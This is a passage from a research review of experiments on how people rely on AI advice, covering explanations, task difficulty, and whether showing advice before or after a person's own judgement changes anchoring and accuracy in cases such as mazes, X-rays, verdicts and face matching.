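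### Explanations in mazes and biographies

Researchers often hope that explanations will help people tell right advice from wrong, but the experimental results are mixed. Among the experiments they reviewed, Raees and Papangelis counted seven in which an intervention made reliance more appropriate, five in which it made reliance less appropriate, and six with no clear effect. Task difficulty may account for some of these differences. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that they did so when the task was easy.

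In the maze experiment, each maze had four possible exits and a simulated model named one of them. The mazes were small (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or large (50 by 50). Half of the 340 participants saw only the model's answer, and the other half also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the model was wrong, the route always went through a wall. In each half, 85 people did small and medium mazes and 85 did large ones. The model was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot studies. This was an advice-first design, so Vasconcelos and colleagues counted every acceptance of a wrong answer as overreliance. Someone choosing exits at random would accept 25% of the wrong answers.

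Without the highlighted route, people accepted wrong answers more often in medium mazes than in small ones. The route clearly reduced overreliance in the large mazes, by 1.74 (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76) on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, which is not in percentage points. The estimated reduction was 0.92 in medium mazes (−0.31 to 2.08) and 0.16 in small ones (−1.68 to 2.17).

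Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that explanations help in hard tasks and make no difference in easy ones. The first part is well supported, and they found the effect again in a later experiment with 114 people. The second part is weaker, because the interval for small mazes is wide enough to include 1.74, the effect found in large mazes. The conclusion also requires a direct comparison of the effects in large and small mazes, but none of their hypotheses made one. There may also have been little overreliance to reduce in small mazes, since people could see the right exit for themselves.

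They explain the result in terms of costs and benefits. A participant can accept the answer, which takes no effort, or check it, which takes effort but earns more right answers. In a large maze, the highlighted route saves a lot of work because she only has to look for a place where it crosses a wall. In a small maze she could have solved the whole thing in about the same time. Several follow-up experiments fit this account:

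- With the route written out in words ("left, up, right"), which is tedious to follow, people relied on wrong answers about as much as with no explanation. However, the researchers recruited this group later and compared it with people from the first experiment, so the comparison was not randomised.
- When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer in the large mazes.
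- People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

The Munich study used a different kind of difficulty. Every biography took about the same effort to read, but some fitted more than one of the five professions on offer. Zhang and colleagues measured this by how much unaided participants disagreed with one another:

$$\text{difficulty} = 1 - \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}$$

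Here *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, and 0.2 is the lowest that share can be with five options. The difficulty is 0.1 if 92% of people choose the same profession and 0.6 if 52% do. The measure doesn't depend on which answer is right, so a biography counts as easy if nearly everyone gives the same wrong answer for it.

Each of the 200 participants first classified nine biographies alone and then 19 with the model's advice, which was wrong for five of the 19. For 97 participants, the screen also highlighted the words that had counted most for or against the model's answer. On easy biographies, people with highlights agreed with the model's wrong answers less often than people without them. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose and seemed to reverse for the hardest biographies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people can use such an explanation to check the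 model only when they already have a good idea of the answer.

The evidence for that change with difficulty is not strong. The p-value was 0.039 for agreement with the model and 0.118 for accuracy. As in the skin-lesion study, agreement with a wrong answer includes people who would have chosen it anyway, and there are more of them on hard biographies. At a difficulty of 0.1, at most 8% of people would have picked the model's wrong answer without advice, but at 0.6 up to 48% might have. When the researchers compared agreement with the answers people gave without advice, they found no significant difference between the two groups at any difficulty. The result also rests on only 14 biographies, many with difficulties between 0.4 and 0.5. The statistical analysis allows for differences between participants but not for the chance that a few biographies were unusual.

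The two findings can both be right. A route through a wall is wrong in a maze of any size, and anyone who sees it will know. But a highlighted word such as "patients" fits a physician, a surgeon and a psychologist, so it cannot settle which of them is correct. An explanation should therefore help most when it makes checking much quicker and the participant knows what a mistake would look like. A researcher could test this by varying effort and ambiguity separately within one task. Both experiments gave the advice first, so they cannot show whether difficulty changes the effect of timing. The next section discusses that question, using anchoring on hard findings in X-rays.

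### Errors on easy cases and on hard cases

People might forgive a model for failing at a task they find hard but lose trust in it when it fails at an easy one. Anthis and colleagues tested this with 577 American adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each participant first watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. The researchers randomly assigned both the number of failures and whether the failures occurred on the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

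Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded. For each diagram, a computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best if they bid what the chance is worth to them. Someone who thinks the tool has a 60% chance of success and cares only about average earnings should bid 30 cents.

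Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Errors lowered bids by less than one might expect. The bids would have been 45, 35 and 25 cents if participants had assumed that the tool would succeed as often for them as it had in the demonstration. But participants had to write their own instructions in the second part, and may have doubted that they could do it well.

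People bid almost the same amount whether the errors were on easy diagrams (23 cents on average) or hard ones (25 cents). The gap could easily be chance, and the experiment was large enough that a true gap of five cents is unlikely. In an exploratory analysis, however, among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five errors on easy diagrams bid less than those who had seen five on hard ones.

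Anthis and colleagues suggest that both patterns were easy to notice because the demonstration ran in order of difficulty, and that people may not mind an odd pattern if they can learn it. The average bids cannot show whether people learned it. Someone who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams should bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones. Because the new diagrams included two simple ones, two complex ones and four in between, her average bid would be about the same as if she had noticed nothing.

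The bids also measure how willing people are to use a tool before they see its output. No participant could accept or reject a wrong answer, so the result does not show whether people catch errors more readily on easy cases. The useful part for a designer is how the study placed the errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues instead spread the model's errors evenly over mazes with short, medium and long solutions so that participants would not notice a pattern. A later section covers deliberately biased errors.

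### Whether the person or the model is better alone

The worked example suggests that whether a study finds AI advice helpful depends heavily on whether people or the AI perform better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found this pattern across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed, which gave 370 comparisons. The researchers expressed each comparison as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

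| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it. The estimated effect of 0.64 may be too high, though, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies with this result. People and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. They did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

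One of the papers they reviewed used the same design for several tasks, with the AI right 73% of the time in each. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. The formula above gives 69% if they followed the AI in about 78% of disagreements without being able to tell right advice from wrong. When they classified photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Following the AI blindly could not have raised their score, because it was less accurate than they were, so they must have been choosing when to follow it.

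Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but the pattern can occur without it. In the worked example, people followed 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice on both the easy and the hard cases. With the model's help, they were more accurate than either the person or the model alone on the easy cases, but less accurate than the model alone on the hard ones. To test the suggestion, researchers would need to compare how often people followed right and wrong advice, which overall accuracy does not show.

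No one randomly assigned people to be better or worse than the AI, so the experiments with strong AI may also differ in their tasks, participants and displays. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten had any condition with outcome feedback. Those ten tended to report better results for the human-AI combination, but the evidence was tentative, and none of the experiments had randomly varied the feedback. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks researchers choose may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory. In more than 95% of the systems in their data, the AI gave advice and a human then made the decision, so the losses do not show what would happen if people and AI divided the work between them.

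### Models that outperform most people

In many tasks, as in the hard cases in the example, the model is now clearly better than the person it advises. In the main analysis by Xu and colleagues, individuals answered 43.5% of the questions correctly, a majority vote of up to three people 49.9%, and GPT-5-mini 68.9%. GPT-5-mini was a small model even when it was new in 2025, so these gaps are probably wider with today's best models.

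People can improve on such a model only when it is wrong and they are right. Xu and colleagues found that this happened on 8.9% of the questions. The model was wrong on about 31%, so people had the right answer for fewer than three in ten of its errors. Even a perfect method of picking the better answer would have reached only about 78% accuracy. When the researchers handed people the questions on which the model had low confidence, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%, or about four more right answers in 952. The model was often just as confident when it was wrong, so its confidence was a poor guide to when people should take over.

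As a model improves, a person must accept a larger share of its right advice to match its accuracy. In the worked example, the person was right and the model wrong in 220 of the 2,000 hard cases, while the model was right and the person wrong in 720. Even if she rejected all the wrong advice, she would have to accept the right advice in at least 69% of those 720 cases to match the model. If the model's accuracy rose to 95% and hers stayed at 55%, the two numbers would be 55 and 855, and she would have to accept at least 94%, so a fairly small amount of unjustified doubt would cancel out everything she gained by catching errors.

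A rise in accuracy with advice is weak evidence that people can oversee a strong model. Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on the questions where its confidence was lowest. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%, a difference of less than one question out of the 122 tested. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but the 5.3-point rise on questions it got wrong was not significant. Most of the gain came from people adopting the model's right answers, and a system could have delivered that gain without them.

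Another method worked better on some questions. The model split each question into parts, and people answered those for which its confidence was low. This raised accuracy by 10 points on one set of factual questions and by 25 points on questions about long texts, though the sizes of these gains are very uncertain because only about 30 questions came from each set. Accuracy did not improve on questions about whether someone was being deceptive. Xu and colleagues think this was because the parts dealt with what a conversation was about and missed the signs of deception.

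Strong models also make overreliance harder to measure, because participants have few errors to catch. A model that is 95% accurate makes about two errors in 40 cases, and some participants will make the same errors themselves. Researchers can add more cases that the model gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues' model was right on 89% of test biographies, but their participants saw it get only 74% right. The extra errors provide more data for each participant, but they also make the advice less reliable, so participants have good reason to trust it less.

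### Errors that no participant could detect

Rejecting wrong advice is only a reasonable goal if something in the case or the explanation indicates that the advice is wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time and a participant has no way to tell which answers are wrong, her best strategy is to accept every answer. Her accuracy would then be 90%, but her overreliance, measured as the share of wrong advice she accepts, would be 100%. A warning that made her more suspicious would lower both her overreliance and her accuracy.

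This is clearest with forecasts. Suppose every defendant in a study has a 30% chance of being arrested again and the model always predicts "no". It is right 70% of the time, and nobody can do better. A participant who overrides it at random in one case out of five avoids a fifth of its errors. Her overreliance falls from 100% to 80%, which looks like an improvement, but her accuracy falls from 70% to 62%.

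Matching the model's accuracy across tasks, as Tsuchiya and Baba did, does not remove this problem. An accuracy of 70% might be close to the best anyone could do in predicting reoffending from eight facts, but well short of the best in predicting income from seven. Most of the wrong advice in the first task would then be unavoidable, while a knowledgeable person could have caught much of it in the second. The overreliance rates for the two tasks would therefore measure different things, even though they would look comparable.

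A designer can find out in advance which errors people could catch, for example by paying a separate group to look for them, with plenty of time and a good bonus. The designer can then report overreliance separately for the errors that some of the group found. A specialist might still catch an error that nobody in the group found, so the group should resemble the people the study is about. This kind of pretest is not possible for forecasts, where a score such as the Brier score is more informative than a count of how often people accepted wrong advice.

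### What to report about a task

Few researchers report enough for a reader to work out how hard their cases were. In *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023) reviewed 127 articles on AI-assisted decisions from 2019 to 2022 and cited only three that considered task complexity in their design. Researchers often chose tasks and features somewhat arbitrarily. Some picked a task because there was plenty of data or because others had used it, and many chose the number of cases to fit their budget. About two-thirds did not say how much was at stake in the decision.

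The review uses task theorist Robert Wood's method of scoring complexity. The method considers how many pieces of information a person must take in, how many steps they must carry out, and how much either changes during the task. For example, a defendant's profile with seven facts and a model's prediction has eight pieces of information. Scores can differ a lot between experiments on nominally the same task. Four experiments on reoffending had between 8 and 11 pieces of information, while a fifth, which also asked about loans and showed many features in scatter plots, had 132.

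These counts help a reader see that two tasks with the same name may have little in common, but they do not measure any of the four kinds of difficulty directly. An explanation counts as extra information, so the highlighted route would raise the score even though it made large mazes easier to check. Each case counts as a step, so fifty simple questions score higher than ten difficult ones. The scores also deliberately leave out the person's ability, although the same case can be easy for a nurse and impossible for a student.

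Salimzadeh and colleagues ask researchers to control task complexity explicitly and to measure and report what participants know about the subject, statistics and AI. They found that simple tasks rarely needed expertise or involved high stakes, while the most complex ones looked more like real work. A result from simple tasks may therefore apply to other simple tasks but not to decisions in a hospital or a court.

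A study's designer could easily report a few more numbers. One set would count the cases that both the person and the model got right, only the person did, only the model did, and neither did. These counts would show how hard the cases were for each, and how many of the model's errors people could have corrected. They require people's answers given without advice, preferably by a separate group. The time people take to check an answer correctly would show how much effort checking takes. For forecasts, comparing the best available model's score with the score for giving the same answer every time would show how much there was to predict.

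## Showing the advice before or after the person's own judgement

An advice-first design collects no unaided answers, which makes people's reliance on the model hard to measure.

### Agreement by influence and by coincidence

Suppose a participant judges 100 cases with two possible answers each, sees the model's answer beside every case, and agrees with it 80 times. Her data would look the same whether she copied the model all 80 times or ignored it and reached the same 80 answers herself.

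Researchers can tell these apart on average by having a separate group judge the same cases without advice. Suppose the model is right in 80 of the 100 cases, and the two groups answer as follows.

| | Unaided | Advice-first |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the model when it is right | 58 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Same answer as the model when it is wrong | 7 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Total agreement | 65 | 80 |

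The advice raised agreement by only 15 cases, so most of the 80 agreements would have happened without it. When the model was wrong, people with advice gave its wrong answer 60% of the time. That figure overstates their overreliance, because unaided people gave the same wrong answer 35% of the time.

Even these figures do not give an exact switch rate. Unaided people disagreed with the model in 35 cases, and at least 15 of those must have become agreements with the advice. All 35 could have, if the advice also led people to reject the model's answer in 20 cases where they would otherwise have chosen it. The switch rate is therefore between 43% (15 of 35) and 100%. It is 43% if nobody drops an answer because the model shares it. That is usually a fair assumption, but there is no way to test it with this design, or to tell which answers changed.

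A judgement-first design can show which answers changed after the advice. The same participant might agree with the model in 65 of her first answers, see the advice, switch in 10 of the 35 disagreements and finish with 75 agreements. The researcher knows which 10 answers she switched and whether the advice was right each time. But agreement is now 75, compared with 80 in the advice-first group. People in the advice-first group may have leaned towards the model in five cases because they saw its answer first, or people in the judgement-first group may have stuck to their own answers in five cases because they had already recorded them. Comparing both groups with the unaided group can't distinguish these explanations, because the unaided group only shows how often people would agree with the model without advice.

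Some researchers put a long gap between the two answers instead. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeat the task two weeks later with a model's estimates. After two weeks, an expert probably remembers little of her first answers and has less reason to defend them. In about 7% of cases, experts whose first estimate was right gave a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. But experts' estimates also vary when they repeat such a task without help, so some of that 7% may be ordinary variation. A comparison group that did the task twice without the model would show how much.

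Rosbach and colleagues also found that the model's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, which they interpret as anchoring. But any use of the advice, including sensible use of a good model, would produce the same result. To show anchoring, a study has to vary when people see the advice.

### Anchoring, commitment and attention

The order might matter for several reasons, the best known of which is anchoring. Someone who sees a risk of 70% before reading a file may start from that number and adjust too little. She may also read the file differently. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, argue that people who see advice first look for evidence that supports it, while people who see it later compare it with the view they have already formed.

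Their participants watched 20 clips of contestants on a television game show and predicted which of them would try to take the whole prize. The contestants almost always promised to share it. An algorithm flagged two clips as very likely to show a contestant who would take it all and two as very likely to show one who would share. When participants saw the flags before the clip, the difference between their predictions for these two kinds of clip became more than five times as large. Flags shown after the clip had a significantly weaker effect, and only the early flags improved accuracy significantly. People who saw the late flags thought the algorithm was about as accurate as the others did, but they said they had relied overwhelmingly on their own beliefs. The stronger influence of early advice was useful here because the algorithm was more accurate than the participants.

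Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also sorted 13 earlier studies by timing. All nine that gave the advice first found an effect on people's decisions, and none of the four that gave it later did. This is weak evidence that timing was the cause, because the studies also differed in their tasks, participants and measures, which ranged from the time workers took to code a medical chart to the length of judges' sentences.

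The second reason is commitment, a reluctance to change an answer once it is on record. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) shows one way it can arise. Almog hired 450 freelancers to sort images. They gave a first answer, saw an AI recommendation, and then gave a final answer. One group knew that the person deciding on further work would see only their accuracy. The second group knew that this person would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI. The second group switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% in the first, and their accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%. Their first answers were no better or worse than the first group's.

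In a follow-up job, the freelancers rated one another, and three extra adoptions of the AI's answer lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. A judgement-first design creates this record of changed answers. Participants in a laboratory study know that someone will look at the record, although their next job usually doesn't depend on it. Professionals may have more to lose. *The Devil’s Advocate*, which reports an experiment with 30 experienced physiatrists (doctors who specialise in rehabilitation), argues that late advice makes contradictions more noticeable and can threaten a senior expert's sense of authority.

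The third is attention, because having to answer first makes people look at the case properly. For this reason, researchers count it among "cognitive forcing functions", features of a display that make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several of these with displays that only showed the AI's recommendation and an explanation. People had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and choose a replacement. The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance, but people tended to trust and like a design less if they did better with it. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding thinking.

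It is hard to say how much of this came from recording a first answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* that the published results combine several forcing designs, including one in which people saw advice only if they asked for it.

If attention is the main reason, people who judge first should reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. If anchoring or commitment is the main reason, they should reject more of both. To separate anchoring from commitment, a study could delay the advice for some participants without asking them for an answer first. They would see the case before the advice but have no recorded answer to defend.

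### Wrong advice about defendants

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments that varied whether people made their own judgement before or after seeing an AI system's assessment. In the first, 150 people in Spain each read three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. An invented AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. One group saw this assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own verdict with the assessment no longer on screen. The other group gave their own verdict first, then saw the assessment and confirmed or changed it. Both groups could answer high, medium or low. The assessment was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. The results for the third case were as follows.

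| Third case | AI assessment first (76 people) | Own verdict first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right in their own verdict | 28 (37%) | 49 (66%) |
| Right when they confirmed or changed the assessment | 26 (34%) | 32 (43%) |
| Accepted the wrong assessment | 15 | 10 |
| Chose "medium" instead | 35 | 32 |

The large difference between 66% and 37% shows that a wrong assessment can damage people's judgement even after it is no longer on screen. But the 66% comes from people who had not yet seen the wrong assessment and the 37% from people who had, so the difference does not show that judging first leads to better decisions. Final answers were right in 43% of cases when people judged first and 37% when they saw the assessment first, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Among people who judged first, the number who were right fell from 49 to 32 once they saw the assessment, so recording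 a right verdict gave them little protection.

Few people accepted the wrong assessment outright, but more ended up at "medium". A researcher who counted only outright acceptance would have reported overreliance of 17% and missed much of the harm. This is a reason to offer more than two answers, or a numerical scale, when the advice might make people doubtful without convincing them.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries judged nine cases, three of them with a wrong assessment. The witness statements were clearer this time, and people gave their verdict on a scale from 0 (low probability of guilt) to 100 (high). When the statements pointed to innocence, the average verdict was 18 before a wrong assessment and 28 after one. When they pointed to guilt, it was 80 before and 71 after. Correct assessments moved verdicts by only 2 to 4 points, and neither difference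 was significant.

Agudo and colleagues conclude that correct advice helps less than it may seem to and that wrong advice does real damage. The choice of cases could explain much of this. The statements left so little doubt that correct advice only matched what people already believed, while wrong advice contradicted it.

The order again made no detectable difference to how people used the assessments. Of those who saw the assessments first, 24% accepted at least one of the three wrong ones, compared with 21% of those who judged first. About 30% of each group gave the right answer in all three cases.

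### Radiologists and physicians

Lay participants, unlike professionals, have no work routine that a new tool could interrupt. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray, while eight recorded their own diagnoses first and could then revise them. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and added a red flag if the score was 60% or higher.

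The advice-first radiologists marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, against 65% for those who judged first. With so few people, this is weak evidence of a difference (p = 0.07 in a one-sided test). Radiologists may also agree with a flag because they would have marked the finding anyway. To separate this from the flag's influence, the researchers could compare findings just above and just below the confidence threshold for a flag. A finding with a confidence of 61% is hardly more likely to be present than one with 59%, but only the first is flagged. If radiologists mark many more findings just above the threshold than just below it, the flag is probably the reason.

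Radiologists in the advice-first group marked 48% of findings just above the threshold and 20% of those just below it. Those in the judgement-first group marked 40% and 25%. In a model fitted to all the findings, the jump at the threshold was 24 percentage points in the advice-first group and 11 in the judgement-first group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). The judgement-first radiologists revised so little that part of their jump probably has a cause other than anchoring, so the difference between the two jumps measures anchoring better than either jump alone.

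Anchoring seemed to depend on difficulty. For findings on which radiologists tend to disagree, the advice-first group marked 73% of those flagged, compared with 64% in the judgement-first group. The gap was close to zero for the other findings. It was also small for findings that need immediate care (67% and 65%). This makes sense if people rely on early advice mainly when the image is ambiguous and a mistake would not be serious. However, the researchers chose this analysis after seeing their main results, and 19 people are too few to confirm the pattern.

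Radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. Lay participants in the skin-lesion study switched in about half of the cases where they disagreed with the AI. The radiologists may have switched less because they had already committed to an answer, or because their expertise often gave them a good reason for it. The layout may also have mattered, since the advice appeared only after they had finished all 33 findings and they had to go back over them. Radiologists who judged first found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, though this difference was not significant. Both groups took about the same time, averaging a little over three minutes per image.

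Final accuracy was 91% with advice first and 90% with judgement first, while the AI alone reached 94%. Overall accuracy is not very informative here, because only 7% of the possible findings were present and someone who marked nothing would have been right 93% of the time. It is more useful to compare results when the AI was right with results when it was wrong. For the findings with the most reliable reference answers, the advice-first group was more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). These differences are small and uncertain, but anchoring or commitment would produce the same pattern. Attention alone would not have made the judgement-first group less accurate when the advice was right.

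Physicians in another experiment did benefit from judging first. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam and Tan asked physicians to think aloud while making diagnoses. One group saw the AI's advice together with the clinical information, another saw the advice after making an initial diagnosis, and a third had no advice. The group that judged first made the best diagnoses, and the group without advice made the worst. Those who judged first were better at telling right advice from wrong, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the physicians reading the clinical information more closely and engaging more actively with the AI's reasoning.

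That result fits the attention explanation and is hard to explain by commitment. The physicians may have differed from the radiologists because they could examine the AI's reasons, while the radiologists had only a flag and a percentage. A doctor has little to engage with when advice contradicts her diagnosis and gives no reason. Thinking aloud may also have mattered. Everyone did it, so it cannot explain the difference between the groups, but a physician who has to say why she is rejecting the advice may take it more seriously than one who can silently move on. The benefit of judging first could therefore be smaller in an ordinary clinic.

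### Face matching and the wrong comparison

Kokje and colleagues ran three experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a face recognition model that was right 92.5% of the time. In two of the experiments, people did not record a first answer. In one of these, 80 people could ask for the model's answer. They asked in 27% of cases and then tended to follow the answer, whether it was right or wrong. When they did not ask, they did better than usual on pairs that the model got wrong and worse on pairs that it got right. Overall, they were about as accurate as when the answer was always on the screen. In the other, people always saw the model's answer and could ask for a score of how similar the faces were, which did not improve their accuracy either.

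In the third experiment, 86 people each did three blocks of 40 pairs. In one block they had no advice, in another the model's answer was always visible, and in another they answered first and saw the model's answer only if it differed from theirs. Kokje and colleagues conclude that people were less likely to follow advice when they saw it after giving a different answer, and that delaying advice reduces overreliance but increases underreliance.

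But the agreement rates behind the first of these conclusions cover different sets of cases. The rate for always-visible advice includes every pair, most of which were easy enough for people to reach the model's answer without help, while the rate for delayed advice includes only pairs on which the person had already disagreed with the model. Kokje and colleagues note that agreement was higher with delayed advice when all pairs are included. Their published breakdown gives the following results per 100 pairs.

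| | Advice always visible | Own answer first, advice if it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, although the model was right | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Wrong, with the same answer as the model | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Right | 92.3 | 93.2 |

People who answered first therefore agreed with the model more often in their final answers, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The difference in overall accuracy was not significant. This pattern of agreement is the opposite of the radiologists' and closer to that in the earlier experiment involving Pennsylvania offenders, where participants who judged first also gave final answers nearer to the model's.

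The way the advice appeared may explain it. These participants knew that they would see the model's answer only when it contradicted theirs, so its appearance warned them that they might be wrong. An answer shown for every pair is easier to ignore. They also got a second look at the pairs they were most likely to have got wrong, and no block in the experiment gave them a second look without advice.

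People switched to the model's answer in 59% of disagreements when the model was right and 16% when it was wrong. Of the 2.8 shared errors per 100 pairs, people had already made 1.9 before seeing any advice. When the advice was always visible, we cannot tell how many of the 2.1 shared errors people would have made without it.

### When following less advice pays off

Many researchers expect judging first to make people accept less wrong advice and also less right advice. Whether that improves decisions depends on how often the model is right. Suppose that moving from advice-first to judgement-first lowers the share of right advice that people end up agreeing with by *a*, and the share of wrong advice by *b*. If the model is right with probability *m* and there are two possible answers, then

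$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1 - m)\,b - m\,a$$

Judging first helps only if *b*/*a* is greater than *m*/(1 − *m*). If the model is right 80% of the time, judging first has to reduce acceptance of wrong advice by more than four times as much as it reduces acceptance of right advice. If the model is right 95% of the time, it has to be more than 19 times as much. On the X-ray findings with the most reliable answers, judging first reduced acceptance of wrong advice by about 4 percentage points and acceptance of right advice by about 2, so it would have helped only if the AI had been right less than two-thirds of the time, and the AI was right far more often than that.

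The experiments do not agree on whether people who judge first follow less advice at all.

| Task | What people did when they judged first, or saw the case before the advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on defendants | Accepted wrong advice about as often | No clear difference |
| Game show clips | Followed the flags less | Only early flags beat no advice |
| Veterinary X-rays | Followed the AI's flags less | No clear difference |
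| Physicians' diagnoses | Told right advice from wrong better | Higher |
| Face matching | Agreed with the model more, right or wrong | No clear difference |

*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) also found that timing had no effect on performance. Advice helped people detect deepfakes, which are videos altered or generated by AI, by the same amount whether it arrived with the video or after an initial evaluation. People could still have used the advice differently in the two cases. For example, if the model is right 80% of the time, accuracy stays the same when people accept right advice 2 percentage points less often and wrong advice 8 points less often.

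These experiments suggest that the order can change how much advice people follow. Whether they follow more or less depends on the task and the display, and accuracy often changes too little for these experiments to detect. A better test would randomly assign the order and include both an unaided group and a group that answers twice without advice. The researcher should then report agreement with right and wrong advice separately, over all cases and not just those where the person initially disagreed with the advice.

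### Equal accuracy with different errors

Accuracy can also stay the same while people exchange one kind of error for another. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how much evidence they need before saying yes. Both measures come from the hit rate *H*, how often people say yes when the answer is yes, and the false alarm rate *F*, how often they say yes when it is no:

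$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

*Z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means a person distinguishes the two better. A higher *c* means she needs more evidence to say yes, and a *c* of 0 means she has no bias towards yes or no.

Suppose someone has a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 20%. Her *d′* is about 1.1 and her *c* about 0.29. If *c* falls by 0.19 and *d′* stays the same, her hit rate rises to 67% and her false alarm rate to 26%. If the right answer is yes half the time, her accuracy rises only from 70% to 71%. But if a yes means accusing a suspect, she accuses about 26 of every 100 innocent people instead of 20.

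Benk and Miller asked 290 participants to look at sets of 16 words and judge whether a given theme linked some of them. A simulated assistant was right 70% of the time. Compared with people who had no help, *c* was 0.19 lower for those given a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those given a recommendation with an explanation. Accuracy and *d′* did not differ significantly between the groups. Another group explored the evidence with the assistant's help but got no recommendation, and their *c* was 0.09 lower, which was not significant. They were also the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given a plain recommendation.

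The shift toward a lower threshold, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, is not always harmful. Unaided participants were very cautious, with an estimated baseline of 1.16, so the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. Whether that is good depends on whether a missed theme or a false alarm is worse, and in a word puzzle neither does any harm. The experiment varied whether people got a recommendation, not when they got it, so it does not show that judging first would keep the threshold stable. It does give researchers who compare the two orders a good reason to report hits and false alarms as well as accuracy, particularly when one error is much worse than the other.

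### Applying results to a workplace that uses the other order

According to Agudo and colleagues, public-sector systems usually show their assessment first, and an official then confirms or changes it. RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons use to assess the risk that inmates will reoffend, works this way. Many laboratory studies instead ask for the person's judgement before showing the advice, so researchers often have to apply results to workplaces that use the opposite order.

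The first answers in a judgement-first study are useful for a workplace that shows the advice first. They show roughly how well people do unaided and how often they make the same mistakes as the model, both of which limit what either order can achieve. First answers can, however, be better than truly unaided ones, as they were in Green and Chen's experiment.

Switch rates do not carry over in the same way. The veterinary radiologists who judged first revised about 5% of the diagnoses on which they disagreed with the AI. But radiologists in the same study who saw the advice first, working on the same X-rays, were more than twice as likely to mark a finding just above the threshold for a flag as one just below it. The low revision rate is therefore not good evidence that radiologists will mostly ignore the flags at a clinic that shows them straight away.

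People can also make the opposite mistake of applying results from advice-first experiments to a workplace that requires a first answer. Such an experiment might show that a model raises accuracy by five points, but this does not mean that doctors who have already signed a diagnosis will reopen it when the model disagrees. They may reopen it readily, like the physicians who thought aloud, or hardly ever, like the radiologists. The hospital would need to measure how often its own staff revise their answers, preferably with advice that sometimes gives reasons and sometimes does not.

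A laboratory finding that an effect exists is more likely to hold elsewhere than a finding about its size. In the experiments with defendants, wrong advice harmed people's judgement whether they saw it before or after forming their own view, so recording a view first does not make an official immune to the system's errors. A finding of no effect is weaker evidence about other settings. The deepfake study found no effect of timing on performance, but timing could still matter in a workplace with harder cases, a different display or more at stake.

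### Combining answers that people and models give independently

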